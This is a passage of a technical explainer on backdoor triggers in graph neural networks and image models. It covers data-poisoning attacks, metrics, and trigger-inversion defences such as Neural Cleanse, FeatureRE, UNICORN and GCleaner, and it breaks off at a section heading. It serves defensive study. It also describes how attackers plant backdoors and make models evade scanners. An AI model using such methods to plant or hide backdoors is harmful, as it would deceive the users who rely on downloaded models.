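# Recovering backdoor triggers from trained graph neural networks

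## Graph neural networks, backdoors and the defender's position

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes as input a graph, which is a set of nodes connected by edges. A graph can represent a molecule (atoms and bonds), a set of payments (transactions and the money that flows between them) or a social network (people and their ties). A GNN can predict, for example, whether a compound is toxic or a transaction is fraudulent.

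A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into a model. The model works normally unless its input contains a certain pattern, the trigger, which makes it predict a class the attacker chose, the target class. Trigger inversion, or trigger recovery, means searching the trained model for a pattern that sets off the backdoor, without access to the data used to plant it. A method called Neural Cleanse did this for image classifiers in 2019, and work on graphs followed from 2020. The pattern the search returns, called the recovered trigger, may differ from the one the attacker planted.

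### Message passing and readout

A GNN receives a graph as two matrices. The adjacency matrix A has one row and one column per node, with a 1 wherever an edge connects two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix X has one row of numbers per node. These might encode an atom's chemical element or, if the dataset has no better features, the node's degree (its number of edges).

Suppose a graph has three nodes in a line, with edges from node 2 to nodes 1 and 3. Each node has a single feature, and the values for nodes 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0 and 2. In one round of message passing, every node collects its neighbours' values and combines them with its own, in this case by addition. Node 1 has only node 2 as a neighbour, so its new value is 1 + 0 = 1. Node 2 adds both neighbours' values to its own and gets 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. Node 3 gets 2 + 0 = 2. A second round does the same with the new values.

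| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features at the start | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| After round 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| After round 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 15 |

After the second round, part of node 1's value has come from node 3, although no edge joins them. In general, a node's value after k rounds depends on everything within k steps of it.

Real GNNs use vectors instead of single numbers and add trained weights to the rule. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) splits each layer into three operations: compute a message for each pair of nodes, aggregate the messages reaching each node, and update the node from the aggregate and its own previous value. In the widely used graph convolutional network, one layer turns the node values Z into σ(D^(−½) (A + I) D^(−½) Z W). Here I adds each node to its own neighbourhood, D holds the degrees and scales the contributions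 by them, W holds the trained weights, and σ is a simple non-linear function. Without D, W and σ, this is the addition in the table. A node's final vector is its embedding.

Node classification typically uses one large graph, and the model predicts a class for each unlabelled node from that node's embedding. Graph classification uses many separate graphs, each with its own class, so the model needs one vector for a whole graph. A readout function produces this vector by pooling the node embeddings, which can be as simple as summing them. In 2018, *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* introduced the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), which pools the embeddings after every round and concatenates the results. For the three-node graph, this would give (3, 6, 15).

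Xi, Pang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Graph Backdoor* that in node classification a trigger can influence only the nodes within K steps of it, where K is the number of layers. In graph classification the readout pools every node, so a trigger anywhere in the graph can reach the prediction.

### What counts as a backdoor, and how to measure one

Write F for a clean model and F_b for its backdoored counterpart, G for a clean graph, G ⊕ t for the same graph with the trigger t in it, and y for the target class. The attacker wants two things to hold for every graph:

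- F_b(G) = F(G)
- F_b(G ⊕ t) = y

The first condition hides the backdoor from anyone who tests the model on ordinary data, and the second makes it useful to the attacker. *Motif-Backdoor* (Zheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a drug-screening model that classifies molecules correctly until a small triangle of nodes appears in one, and then labels a poisonous compound as benign. Attackers usually plant the backdoor by poisoning the training data. They add the trigger to a small share of the training graphs and label those graphs as the target class, so the model learns to associate the two. In an adversarial example, by contrast, the attacker computes a perturbation for one input to a model that nobody has tampered with.

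Neither condition holds perfectly in practice, so researchers report two rates. One is clean accuracy, the accuracy on inputs without a trigger. Comparing it between a clean and a backdoored model shows how well the backdoor is hidden. On a dataset of Twitter accounts, *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) reports 71 percent for the clean model and 69 percent for the backdoored one. For a defender with sixty test graphs, that difference is about one extra mistake.

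The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trigger-carrying inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Zhang, Jia and colleagues count only graphs whose true class is a different one, because graphs already in the target class would count as successes whether or not the trigger had any effect. The ASR still needs to be compared with the rate for a clean model. On their Bitcoin data, a clean model misclassified 40 percent of the non-target graphs as the target class without the trigger and 51 percent with it. The backdoored model reached 78 percent with the trigger. A defence that restored the clean Bitcoin model would therefore leave an ASR of about half. A defence that brought the ASR close to zero on such data would have done more than undo the attack, perhaps by making the model predict the target class less often overall. The Twitter data provide a better test in this respect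 because the clean model's rates were lower, at 19 percent without the trigger and 24 percent with it, while the backdoored model reached 82 percent.

### The triggers a defender may face

An image trigger is a set of pixel values, but in a graph an attacker can change both the node features and the edges. *HeteroBA* (2025) divides existing attacks into those that alter node features and those that add or remove edges. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds a third group that does both.

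The division between edges and features is not clean, because message passing mixes them. In the three-node example, adding an edge between nodes 1 and 3 raises the total after round 1 from 6 to 9. Changing node 2's feature from 0 to 1, with the same edges as before, also gives 9. A search that can vary both could therefore return a feature change when the attacker had planted an edge. When a node's only feature is its degree, as in all the data that Zhang, Jia and colleagues used, any change to the edges also changes the features.

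Their own trigger is the simplest kind, a fixed random subgraph, which is one small pattern of connections that the attacker imposes on some of a graph's nodes. It is a universal trigger, meaning that the same pattern works on nearly every input. In a side experiment, they drew a new random pattern of the same size and density for every graph, and the ASR on Twitter was 81 percent, against 82 percent for the fixed pattern. They suspect that the random patterns are similar enough for the model to treat them alike. If so, the model has learned a family of patterns that includes the planted one, which may make the planted one hard to recover exactly.

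Placement, the choice of which nodes the trigger replaces or attaches to, can matter as much as the trigger's pattern. On the Twitter dataset, the attack success rate was 82 percent with randomly chosen nodes and 28 percent with the most densely connected ones. On COLLAB, a dataset of scientific collaborations, four ways of choosing the nodes all gave rates between 74 and 76 percent.

Xi and colleagues' attack, GTA, uses an adaptive trigger instead of a fixed pattern. A trained generator produces a new subgraph, with its own edges and node features, to fit each input graph. On one toxicity task, GTA reached an ASR of 99.8 percent, while the better of two universal triggers reached 85.5 percent. A bigger problem for the defender than the higher ASR is that there may be no single pattern to find, because the attacker has a rule for making patterns. Xi and colleagues also tested a form of trigger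 inversion against GTA, with discouraging results.

A motif is a small subgraph that occurs in a kind of network significantly more often than expected by chance. Zheng and colleagues used motifs of three and four nodes as triggers, including the triangle. They found that motifs that are rare in the dataset are more effective triggers. A rare motif can still occur naturally in the dataset, so a defender who recovers a triangle still has to determine whether it is a trigger or ordinary structure.

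The last kind of trigger changes node features and leaves every edge in place. Xu, Xue and Picek (2021), in *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, studied node classification in two citation networks and used fixed values in a tenth of a node's feature dimensions as the trigger. The ASR was over 84 percent, and clean accuracy fell by less than 2.5 points. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies the idea to graph classification, on the grounds that a changed edge is easy to notice in a graph of a dozen nodes. A search over edges alone cannot recover this kind of trigger.

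### What the defender has and lacks

The defender in this literature has a trained model and a small amount of clean data. *No Matter What You Do* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the recovery and removal method GCleaner, gives the defender 3 percent of the data by default and tests the method with as little as 1 percent. These percentages are of the whole dataset, so with 2,000 graphs the defender would have 60, or 20 at the low end. In a harsher setting, the defender has none of the original data and uses a different public dataset instead.

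At the outset, the defender knows almost nothing about the attack, including whether there is a backdoor at all. The defender does not have the poisoned training graphs and does not know the target class or the trigger's kind, size or placement. Zhang, Sun and colleagues allow the trigger any form, location and size. In the survey *Graph Neural Backdoor*, Yang, Li and Li (2024) call a defence white-box when the defender knows the model's architecture, parameters and training process, and grey-box when that knowledge is partial. Trigger inversion falls between the two, because it needs enough access to the parameters to compute gradients but does not need the training history.

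People who reuse another party's model are usually in this position. Labelled graphs are scarce in many fields and training is expensive, so users download pre-trained GNNs from public repositories or, as Yang and colleagues describe, pay a cloud company to do the training. Either way, they receive the weights while someone else controls the data and the training run. *BadGraph* (2025) also identifies third-party models and datasets as the common source of the threat. Poisoned datasets are slightly easier to defend against, because the defender has the poisoned graphs and can look for the trigger in them.

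Xi and colleagues modelled the typical arrangement, in which the user adds a small classifier to a pre-trained GNN and trains the whole system further on data for their task, a step called fine-tuning. The attacker knew neither the classifier nor the fine-tuning method. They backdoored a publicly available model pre-trained on 456,000 molecules. After fine-tuning, the ASR was still 96.4 percent on one task and 99.0 percent on another.

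Fine-tuning on more clean data weakens the backdoor further, but only slowly. Zhang, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned models backdoored with GTA on a protein dataset. With clean data amounting to 20 percent, the ASR fell from an average of about 94 percent to 63, 39 and 23 percent on three GNN architectures. Few users who download a model have that much clean data. They could discard a suspect model, but it would be hard to replace for the same reasons that led them to download it.

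Inspection by eye does not help much either. *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability* (2022) observes that people mostly cannot tell the true class from a graph's structure and features. A wrong prediction therefore does not stand out, as it would for a stop sign with a sticker on it, which a person can still recognize.

A defender can examine which parts of a graph a prediction depends on. Tools that score those parts are called explainers, and the one that recurs in this field is GNNExplainer. Given a trained GNN, a graph and a prediction, it returns a small subgraph and a small subset of the node features that most influence that prediction. It learns two masks of values between 0 and 1, one over the edges and one over the feature dimensions. Gradient descent adjusts the masks so that the masked graph still yields the original prediction, with a penalty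 for keeping too much, and a threshold then removes the low values. On molecules that cause mutations, Ying and colleagues found that it picked out carbon rings and the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂, which chemists already knew to be mutagenic. In graph classification, the returned subgraph need not be connected. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues use the output to score each node by how much it contributes to the prediction. Attackers can use GNNExplainer too, as Xu and colleagues did to choose where to place their triggers. Because it explains one prediction at a time, it can reveal a trigger only if the graph being explained contains one.

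### The benchmark datasets

GCleaner's evaluation uses four graph-classification datasets, all with class 1 as the target.

| Dataset | Graphs | Average nodes | Classes | Target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 2,000 | 15.69 | 2 | 1 |
| Bitcoin | 1,174 | 14.63 | 2 | 1 |
| Fingerprint | 1,661 | 8.15 | 4 | 1 |
| COLLAB | 5,000 | 73.49 | 3 | 1 |

The AIDS graphs are molecules, classified as active or inactive against HIV. An appendix to the GCleaner paper mistakenly describes them as patient records. Each Bitcoin graph is a transaction and the other transactions that exchange money with it. Class 1 means legitimate, so the attacker wants fraudulent transactions to be classified as legitimate. The Fingerprint graphs represent the shapes of fingerprints. Each COLLAB graph is a researcher's network of collaborators, and the class is the researcher's branch of physics.

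Results reported under the same dataset name are not always comparable. Zhang, Jia and colleagues used a Bitcoin dataset of 658 graphs, while Xi and colleagues used a single Bitcoin graph of 5,664 nodes for node classification. Xi and colleagues also chose the smallest class as the target, which is class 0 in AIDS and class 2 in Fingerprint.

The graphs in these datasets are small, so the triggers are too. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues use a default trigger size of 20 percent of the nodes in an average graph, which is about fifteen nodes on COLLAB, three on AIDS and Bitcoin, and fewer than two on Fingerprint. Two nodes can share only one edge, so a search has hardly any structure to recover on Fingerprint.

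Class imbalance affects both ASR and clean accuracy. On AIDS, the target class holds 1,600 of the 2,000 graphs. With a fifth of the data set aside for testing, only about 80 test graphs belong to the other class, so each one changes the ASR by more than a percentage point. On Bitcoin, the target class is the smaller one, with 329 graphs in class 1 and 845 in class 0. A model that always predicted class 0 would have an accuracy of 72 percent and an ASR of zero. The backdoored Bitcoin models in the GCleaner experiments had clean accuracies between 68 and 70 percent before any defence, which is slightly worse than always predicting class 0 if the test split keeps the dataset's proportions.

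## How trigger inversion works on images

Trigger inversion on graphs borrows most of its parts from image methods. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) looks for a class that is suspiciously easy to move images into. In a clean model, moving images of every other class into class y takes a substantial change, because the change has to override whatever each image shows. In a backdoored model, the trigger does this for any image, so the change into the target class never needs to be larger than the trigger. An attacker who wants to avoid notice will keep the trigger small, so the target class should be much easier to reach than the others.

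### The search for a mask and a pattern

For each class in turn, the method searches for the smallest patch that sends all of the defender's clean images to that class. The search has two unknowns. The pattern p holds a colour for every pixel. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel position and determines how strongly the pattern shows there. Applying both to an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

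where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A pixel keeps its colour where the mask is 0 and takes the pattern's colour where the mask is 1. In between, the two blend: with a mask value of 0.5, a pixel of brightness 0.2 and a pattern value of 1 give 0.6. Earlier attacks replaced pixels outright, so their masks contain only zeros and ones. The search allows intermediate values because gradient descent has to change the mask in small steps.

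For a candidate class y, the search adjusts m and p to minimise the following over the clean images, while the model f stays fixed:

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ‖m‖₁

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives class y a low probability. Minimising this term alone could produce any patch that works, including one that covers the whole image with a picture of class y. The second term penalises the patch's size, measured by the L1 norm ‖m‖₁. This norm is the sum of the mask values, so a patch that fully replaces 16 pixels has a norm of 16. The weight λ balances the two terms. Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the model still classifies more than 99 percent of the images as y.

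Any class could be the target, so the defender has to repeat the search for each one. On a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, one search took 14.6 seconds on average and the full scan took 5.2 hours. But the ranking of classes by mask size settled after about ten steps, so Wang and colleagues could stop there and finish the search only for the 100 classes with the smallest masks and another 100 chosen at random. This reduced the scan to 1.3 hours.

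### The outlier test

The searches produce one mask size per class, and the defender then checks whether the smallest is abnormally small. Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD) for this, which is the median of the distances between the mask sizes and their median. The anomaly index of a class is the distance between its mask size and the median, divided by 1.4826 × MAD.

Suppose a model has five classes, with mask sizes of 50, 48, 52, 47 and 12. The median is 48, and the distances from it are 2, 0, 4, 1 and 36. The median distance is 2, so the divisor is 1.4826 × 2 = 2.97.

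| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 50 | 48 | 52 | 47 | 12 |
| Distance from the median | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 36 |
| Anomaly index | 0.7 | 0 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

For normally distributed values, 1.4826 × MAD estimates the standard deviation, so the constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations. Fewer than 5 percent of such values lie more than two standard deviations from the centre, so the threshold is 2. A class is flagged only if its mask is unusually small. Class 5's index far exceeds the threshold, so the defender would conclude that class 5 is the target class and that its mask and pattern are the recovered trigger.

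If the mean and standard deviation were used instead of the median, class 5 would be less than two standard deviations below the mean, because its own low value pulls the mean down and inflates the standard deviation.

The test also flags classes too easily. If class 5 had needed a mask of 41 instead of 12, its index would be 2.4, and the defender would flag it even though it is only slightly easier to reach than the rest. When there are many classes, some will be flagged by chance. The index also cannot flag either class when there are only two.

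### The original results

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They made four using BadNets, which poisons the training data with a trigger, in this case a white square covering about 1 percent of the image. The other two came from an earlier attack, the Trojan Attack, and had triggers that covered 7 percent of the image and were designed to strongly excite chosen neurons. All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean counterparts were below 2.

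| Model | Classes | L1 norm of planted trigger | L1 norm of recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 16 | 15 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 23 |
| PubFig (faces) | 65 | 576 | 171 |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311 |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574 |

On YouTube Face, the test also flagged 23 clean classes, roughly as many as expected by chance. If the mask sizes were normally distributed, about 29 of the 1,283 classes would fall below the threshold. The only other false alarm was one class in Trojan Square.

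In the four BadNets models, the recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the planted one and looked roughly like it, with some pixels missing. In the two Trojan Attack models, it appeared elsewhere in the image, looked different and was far smaller than the planted one. All the recovered triggers still had an ASR above 97.5 percent. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the differences. The model may not have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour, and the size penalty removes any pixel that the backdoor does not need.

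The mismatch affected the first of their two repair methods, pruning, which switches off the neurons that respond most to the recovered trigger. After they pruned 30 percent of the neurons in one layer of Trojan Square, the recovered trigger's ASR fell to 10.1 percent, but the planted trigger's was still 87.3 percent. A defender who tested the repair with the recovered trigger would have thought it nearly complete.

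Unlearning worked better. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the original training data, added the recovered trigger to a fifth of those images, kept the correct labels and trained each model on the result for one pass. The planted trigger's attack success rate fell to 6.7 percent or less on all six models. The same training without the added trigger left the rate above 93 percent on the BadNets models.

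These results established the method under favourable conditions. Each model had one fixed patch, and the search used the full training set, whereas a defender of a graph model may have only sixty graphs.

### What the method takes for granted

Neural Cleanse depends on five premises, and Wang and colleagues tested several of them themselves.

The search looks for a single patch, so the trigger has to be universal, meaning that it works on images from every class. If an attacker trains a partial backdoor that works only on images from certain classes, a search over all images is likely to miss it, and the defender has to search every pair of source and target classes separately. This worked in a test on MNIST, which has 90 such pairs, but YouTube Face has about 1.6 million, and searching them at 14.6 seconds each would take nine months. Several triggers for the same target class are easier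 to handle. In a test on GTSRB with nine white squares in different positions, one run found and removed only one trigger, but three rounds of searching and unlearning brought the attack success rate of all nine below 5 percent. Composite triggers, which combine several patterns, remain difficult according to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025).

The trigger also has to be small for the test to detect it. As Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on GTSRB, the recovered mask grew with it. Beyond 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, the mask was no smaller than those of clean classes, and the anomaly index fell below 2. The limit depends on how large the clean classes' masks are. It was 18 percent of the image on MNIST, while on YouTube Face the test still detected triggers covering 39 percent.

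Trigger inversion on images relies on a common coordinate system, which graphs lack because their nodes have no fixed positions. Each entry of the mask refers to the same position in every image, so the search can combine information from all of them. This fails when the trigger's position varies. In object detection, where a model locates and names several objects in a picture, the trigger can be attached to any of them, so the defender has to search over positions as well as patterns. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition round with a limit of ten minutes per model, in which existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse needed 50 hours on average. ODSCAN, a method built for the task, needed a few hundred seconds because it tries many positions briefly and then continues only with the promising ones.

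Trigger inversion needs gradients for every part of the pattern, so each part must be adjustable in small steps, as a pixel's brightness is. Words are discrete, so DBS, a text method in the TrojAI programme, searches over weighted averages of all the words in the vocabulary. A blend of thousands of words is not a usable trigger, so DBS gradually forces the weight onto a single word. If it does this too early, the search gets stuck on a word that does not work. A trigger can also have two parts, such as a patch in an image and a word in a question about it, with neither sufficient alone. TIJO, another method from the programme, searches for both parts jointly. It raised the area under the curve (AUC) from 0.6 to 0.92, where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one.

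Gradient-based searches can fail even on ordinary images. *Pick your Poison* (2023) notes that Neural Cleanse can get stuck in local minima and miss the simple patches it was designed to find. An attacker can also make these searches miss a backdoor. GRASP, an attack that Reese and colleagues describe, does this by altering how quickly the model's output changes near trigger-carrying inputs.

Finally, the outlier test works only if most classes are clean and clean classes need larger changes than the target class. When Wang and colleagues planted separate triggers for more than 8 of the 43 classes on GTSRB, the test stopped working because small masks were no longer unusual. The search still recovered the trigger for every infected class, so a person looking through the recovered patterns could have noticed them. False positives come from patterns that work although nobody planted them. In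 *Pick your Poison*, a trigger recovered for the "airplane" class of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, resembles an airplane.

### From pixels to internal features

Later attacks on images replaced the patch with other triggers. One applies an Instagram-style filter, which changes every pixel. Another, WaNet, warps the image slightly, so the colour change at each pixel depends on the image. A third, the input-aware attack, generates a different pattern for each image, much as GTA does for graphs.

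In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) introduced FeatureRE, a method for these attacks. They compared it on CIFAR-10 with four other inversion methods, using 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each attack. The other methods mostly keep Neural Cleanse's formulation. One of them, K-Arm, saves time by concentrating on the classes whose masks shrink fastest.

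| Method | Patch: detected | Filter: detected | Warping: detected | Input-aware: detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 18 | 13 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepInspect | 20 | 6 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| TABOR | 20 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| K-Arm | 20 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 20 | 18 | 18 | 19 | 1 |

All the older methods work on the patch trigger. Against warping and input-aware triggers, TABOR flags three backdoored models and three clean ones, so its results don't help distinguish between them.

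FeatureRE splits the model into a first part, h, which turns an image into a vector of internal features, and a second part, g, which turns those features into a prediction. By default, it splits the model at the last convolutional layer. Wang, Mei and colleagues observed that triggered images differ in their pixels but have the same values for a few internal features. Suppose there are three features and the trigger always sets the third to 5. The first two can then take any values, but the feature vectors of triggered images all lie on the plane where the third equals 5. With more features, this plane becomes a hyperplane.

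The search looks for that hyperplane with a mask m and a pattern t, as in Neural Cleanse, but both now apply to features:

minimise ℓ(y, g((1 − m) ⊙ h(x) + m ⊙ t))

Features have no natural range as colours do, so an unrestricted search could return values that no image produces. To prevent this, FeatureRE also trains a network T that turns clean images into triggered ones, and it sets t to the average masked features of T's outputs. It then imposes three constraints:

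- T(x) must stay close to x, because an attacker wants triggered images to look normal.
- The masked features of the triggered images must vary little from image to image, which keeps them near one hyperplane.
- The mask may cover only about 5 percent of the features.

The second constraint is the new one. It assumes that the trigger has the same internal effect in every image, rather than that the trigger itself is the same. The third still assumes the trigger is small, but in features rather than pixels. FeatureRE also drops the outlier test and instead flags a class if the recovered features make the model assign more than 80 percent of images to it, regardless of how easy the other classes are to reach.

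Across the CIFAR-10 models in the table and two smaller sets, FeatureRE classified 93 percent of models correctly, using ten clean images per class. Adjusting its thresholds to miss fewer backdoors can make it flag more clean models. When Wang, Mei and colleagues let T change the images more, FeatureRE detected all 20 input-aware backdoors instead of 19 but flagged three clean models instead of one. To remove backdoors, they reversed the sign of the masked features, which cut the average ASR from 96.76 to 0.26 percent and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point.

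An attacker who knows the method can break the assumption it relies on. Wang, Mei and colleagues trained backdoored models with an extra penalty that entangled the trigger's features with the ordinary ones, and detection accuracy fell to 65 percent, where guessing would give 50. The penalty also lowered clean accuracy from 94 to 87 percent, but a defender would notice the drop only by knowing how accurate a clean model should be.

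The same group took a more general approach the following year. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, kept the mask and the pattern but let the search choose the space in which to apply them:

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ p)

Here φ converts an image into some other representation and φ⁻¹ converts it back. A filter that changes every pixel may be a small, fixed pattern in a suitable representation. If φ leaves the image unchanged, the formula reduces to Neural Cleanse. UNICORN trains one network as φ and another as φ⁻¹, and requires that an image passed through both come back almost unchanged. It also limits the mask to 10 percent of the new representation and requires the triggered image to look similar to the original.

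With so much freedom, the search could find a transformation that disrupts any model and is unrelated to the backdoor. UNICORN therefore adds a disentanglement constraint. It combines the features that the recovered trigger activates in one image with the remaining features of another, clean image. If the search has found the backdoor, the model should still predict the target class, whatever the second image shows. Without this constraint, the average ASR of the recovered triggers on one architecture fell from 94 to 65 percent.

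The constraint improves detection only slightly without the learned transformation. When Wang, Mei and colleagues added it to Neural Cleanse, detection accuracy on a filter attack rose from 52.5 to 55 percent. The full method, UNICORN, detected all 20 models with that filter backdoor and 18 of 20 with the warping backdoor, while Neural Cleanse detected 2 and 8. Each method wrongly flagged one of 20 clean models. Across eight attacks and a range of architectures, UNICORN's recovered triggers had an average attack success rate of 95.6 percent. UNICORN takes 2.7 times as long to run as Neural Cleanse.

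### Image inversion since 2025

The largest body of test results comes from TrojAI, a programme in which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, gave competing teams sets of models to scan. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme. In the four image-classification rounds of 2020 and early 2021, the best inversion method in each round reached an AUC between 0.91 and 0.93. Another team's inversion methods reached only 0.61 to 0.71 in three of those rounds, so implementation evidently matters a great deal.

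The teams also had a collection of models known to be clean or backdoored, which a defender with one downloaded model lacks. TopoTrigger, one of the stronger methods, passes its recovered triggers to a second classifier trained on such a collection. Its accuracy rose by about ten points for every tenfold increase in the collection's size.

Recent work has moved to CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space and classifies an image by finding the class description closest to it. *InverTune* (2025) first identifies the target class with a small local patch, which assumes that the trigger is small. It then searches for a mask and a pattern in the embedding space, and this second step can reconstruct triggers that cover the whole image. *GARD* (2026) tested the first step on a CLIP model with a backdoor whose target class was "banana". InverTune identified the class correctly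 with the original local trigger, but chose "screen" when the trigger was a faint pattern spread over the whole image, although the backdoor still had an ASR of 94 percent.

*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) uses no mask. The recovered trigger can change every pixel, but by at most 4/255 of the brightness range, so it has to be faint instead of small in area. The search maximises the gap between the candidate class's score and the highest score among the other classes. It uses unlabelled images from outside the model's own task, so the defender doesn't need any of the original data.

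Researchers have also reconsidered how closely a recovered trigger needs to match the planted one. According to *Isolate Trigger* (2025), precision used to seem unimportant because, once the defender knew the target class, unlearning brought the ASR below 30 percent even with random images in place of the trigger. Newer attacks hide the trigger among the ordinary features of the source class, and an imprecise search may recover those features instead. *Isolate Trigger* reports that more precise inversion improves detection and repair, though full-image triggers remain much harder.

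Recovering the planted trigger exactly may not be enough to remove a backdoor if other patterns also activate it. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor as a region of the model's feature space and defines an alternative trigger as any other change to the input that leads into the same region. Even if a defender trains the model to ignore the planted trigger, an alternative trigger could still reach that region.

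## Why graph triggers are harder to search for

Neural Cleanse's image search cannot be applied directly to graphs because edges have no intermediate values, nodes have no fixed positions, and edge changes and feature changes have no common unit. Message passing also makes the search harder, because different combinations of edges and features can produce the same embedding.

### Edges are either present or absent

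Gradient descent computes how a slight change to an input would affect the loss, then moves the input slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An adjacency matrix contains only zeros and ones, so a slight change to it does not give another graph. The simplest remedy is relaxation, in which the defender lets each entry take any value between 0 and 1 during the search and rounds the result at the end. A GNN's formulas accept such values, so an edge of weight 0.4 passes on 40 percent of a neighbour's message. GNNExplainer's edge mask is a relaxation of this kind.

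However, rounding can make the recovered trigger useless. In the three-node line with features 1, 0 and 2, an extra edge of weight w between nodes 1 and 3 raises the total after one round from 6 to 6 + 3w. If a model predicts the target class whenever the total exceeds 7, a penalty on trigger size will push w down to just above one third, because a larger w increases the penalty without changing the prediction. Rounding then removes the edge and returns the total to 6, so the trigger fails, although a full edge would have worked.

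GCleaner, by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, rounds the trigger's edges at every step. A small network generates a continuous matrix for the edges. The forward pass, which computes the prediction, rounds every entry to 0 or 1, so the loss is always computed on a real graph. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, uses the continuous values.

This technique comes from binary neural networks, whose weights and internal values can each take only two values. Rounding is a step function, and its derivative is zero almost everywhere, as the survey *Binary Neural Networks* (2020) explains. Ordinary gradients would therefore vanish at the rounding step. The straight-through estimator replaces that zero derivative and passes the gradient on as if no rounding had happened. *Binarized Neural Networks* (2016) traces the idea to lectures by Geoffrey Hinton in 2012 and adds a cut-off for values far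 from the threshold. Let z be the continuous value, let t be 1 if z is above 0 and 0 otherwise, and let C be the loss. In the notation of *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026), the rule is

∂C/∂z = ∂C/∂t if −1 ≤ z ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the edge between nodes 1 and 3 starts at z = −0.2, so it is absent. Let the loss be minus the total, so that lowering the loss raises the total. A full edge adds 3 to the total, so the gradient with respect to t is −3, and the estimator assigns the same gradient to z. With a learning rate of 0.1, z moves from −0.2 to 0.1. The edge appears, and the total rises from 6 to 9. In a longer search, z would take many such small steps before the edge switched on or off.

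The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but the search can only add or remove a whole edge. In this example, the gradient correctly predicts the effect of a whole edge because the total is linear in w. In a GNN with several layers and non-linear functions, it can be a poor guide. The cut-off also blocks the gradient once z falls below −1, so the edge stays absent even if later changes to the trigger would have made it useful. According to *Binary Neural Networks*, practitioners sometimes drop the cut-off for this reason.

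Node features can be discrete as well. In the citation networks used for node classification, each feature is 1 if a publication contains a certain word and 0 if it does not. For COLLAB, *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* uses one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the position for the node's degree and 0 elsewhere. GCleaner binarises the edges but leaves the features continuous, so on a dataset of molecules it could return a node that is half carbon and half nitrogen. Such a node might activate the backdoor, but no attacker could have planted it in a real molecule.

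### The number of candidate triggers

A trigger with n nodes has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of nodes, and each pair either has an edge or does not, so there are 2^(n(n − 1)/2) possible topologies (patterns of connections). The table shows the number of topologies for GCleaner's default trigger size, which is 20 percent of the nodes in an average graph, rounded to a whole number.

| Dataset | Trigger nodes | Pairs of nodes | Possible topologies |
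|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| AIDS | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Bitcoin | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| COLLAB | 15 | 105 | 4 × 10³¹ |

These are labelled topologies, which treat the nodes as distinguishable. Without labels, three nodes have only four topologies (with zero, one, two or three edges), and fifteen nodes have about 3 × 10¹⁹. Testing a million of those per second would still take about a million years. The labels usually matter anyway, because a trigger's nodes can differ in their features and in their connections to the rest of the graph.

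On the other three datasets, a defender could try every topology and would mostly have to search over features and placement. If each node of an AIDS trigger can be one of ten chemical elements, the 8 topologies become 8,000 triggers. Each can be placed on 560 different sets of three nodes in a 16-node graph, which allows about 4.5 million different modifications. On COLLAB, the choice of 15 nodes out of 73 multiplies the number of possible modifications by about 1.5 × 10¹⁵. The defender also does not know the trigger's size, and going from 15 to 16 nodes multiplies the number of topologies by 32,768.

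A gradient search can succeed even in a very large space. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 brightness levels each, which allows about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ patterns, and Neural Cleanse still finds the trigger. One gradient computation gives a direction for all 784 pixels at once, so the search doesn't have to list the alternatives. The size of the space matters more on graphs because the gradients are less reliable. When they point the wrong way, the defender has to try alternatives one at a time, which is easy with 8 topologies and impossible with 10³¹. Of GCleaner's four datasets, only COLLAB tests whether a method can recover large structures, so success on AIDS, Bitcoin or Fingerprint is weak evidence that it can.

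### Placement without coordinates

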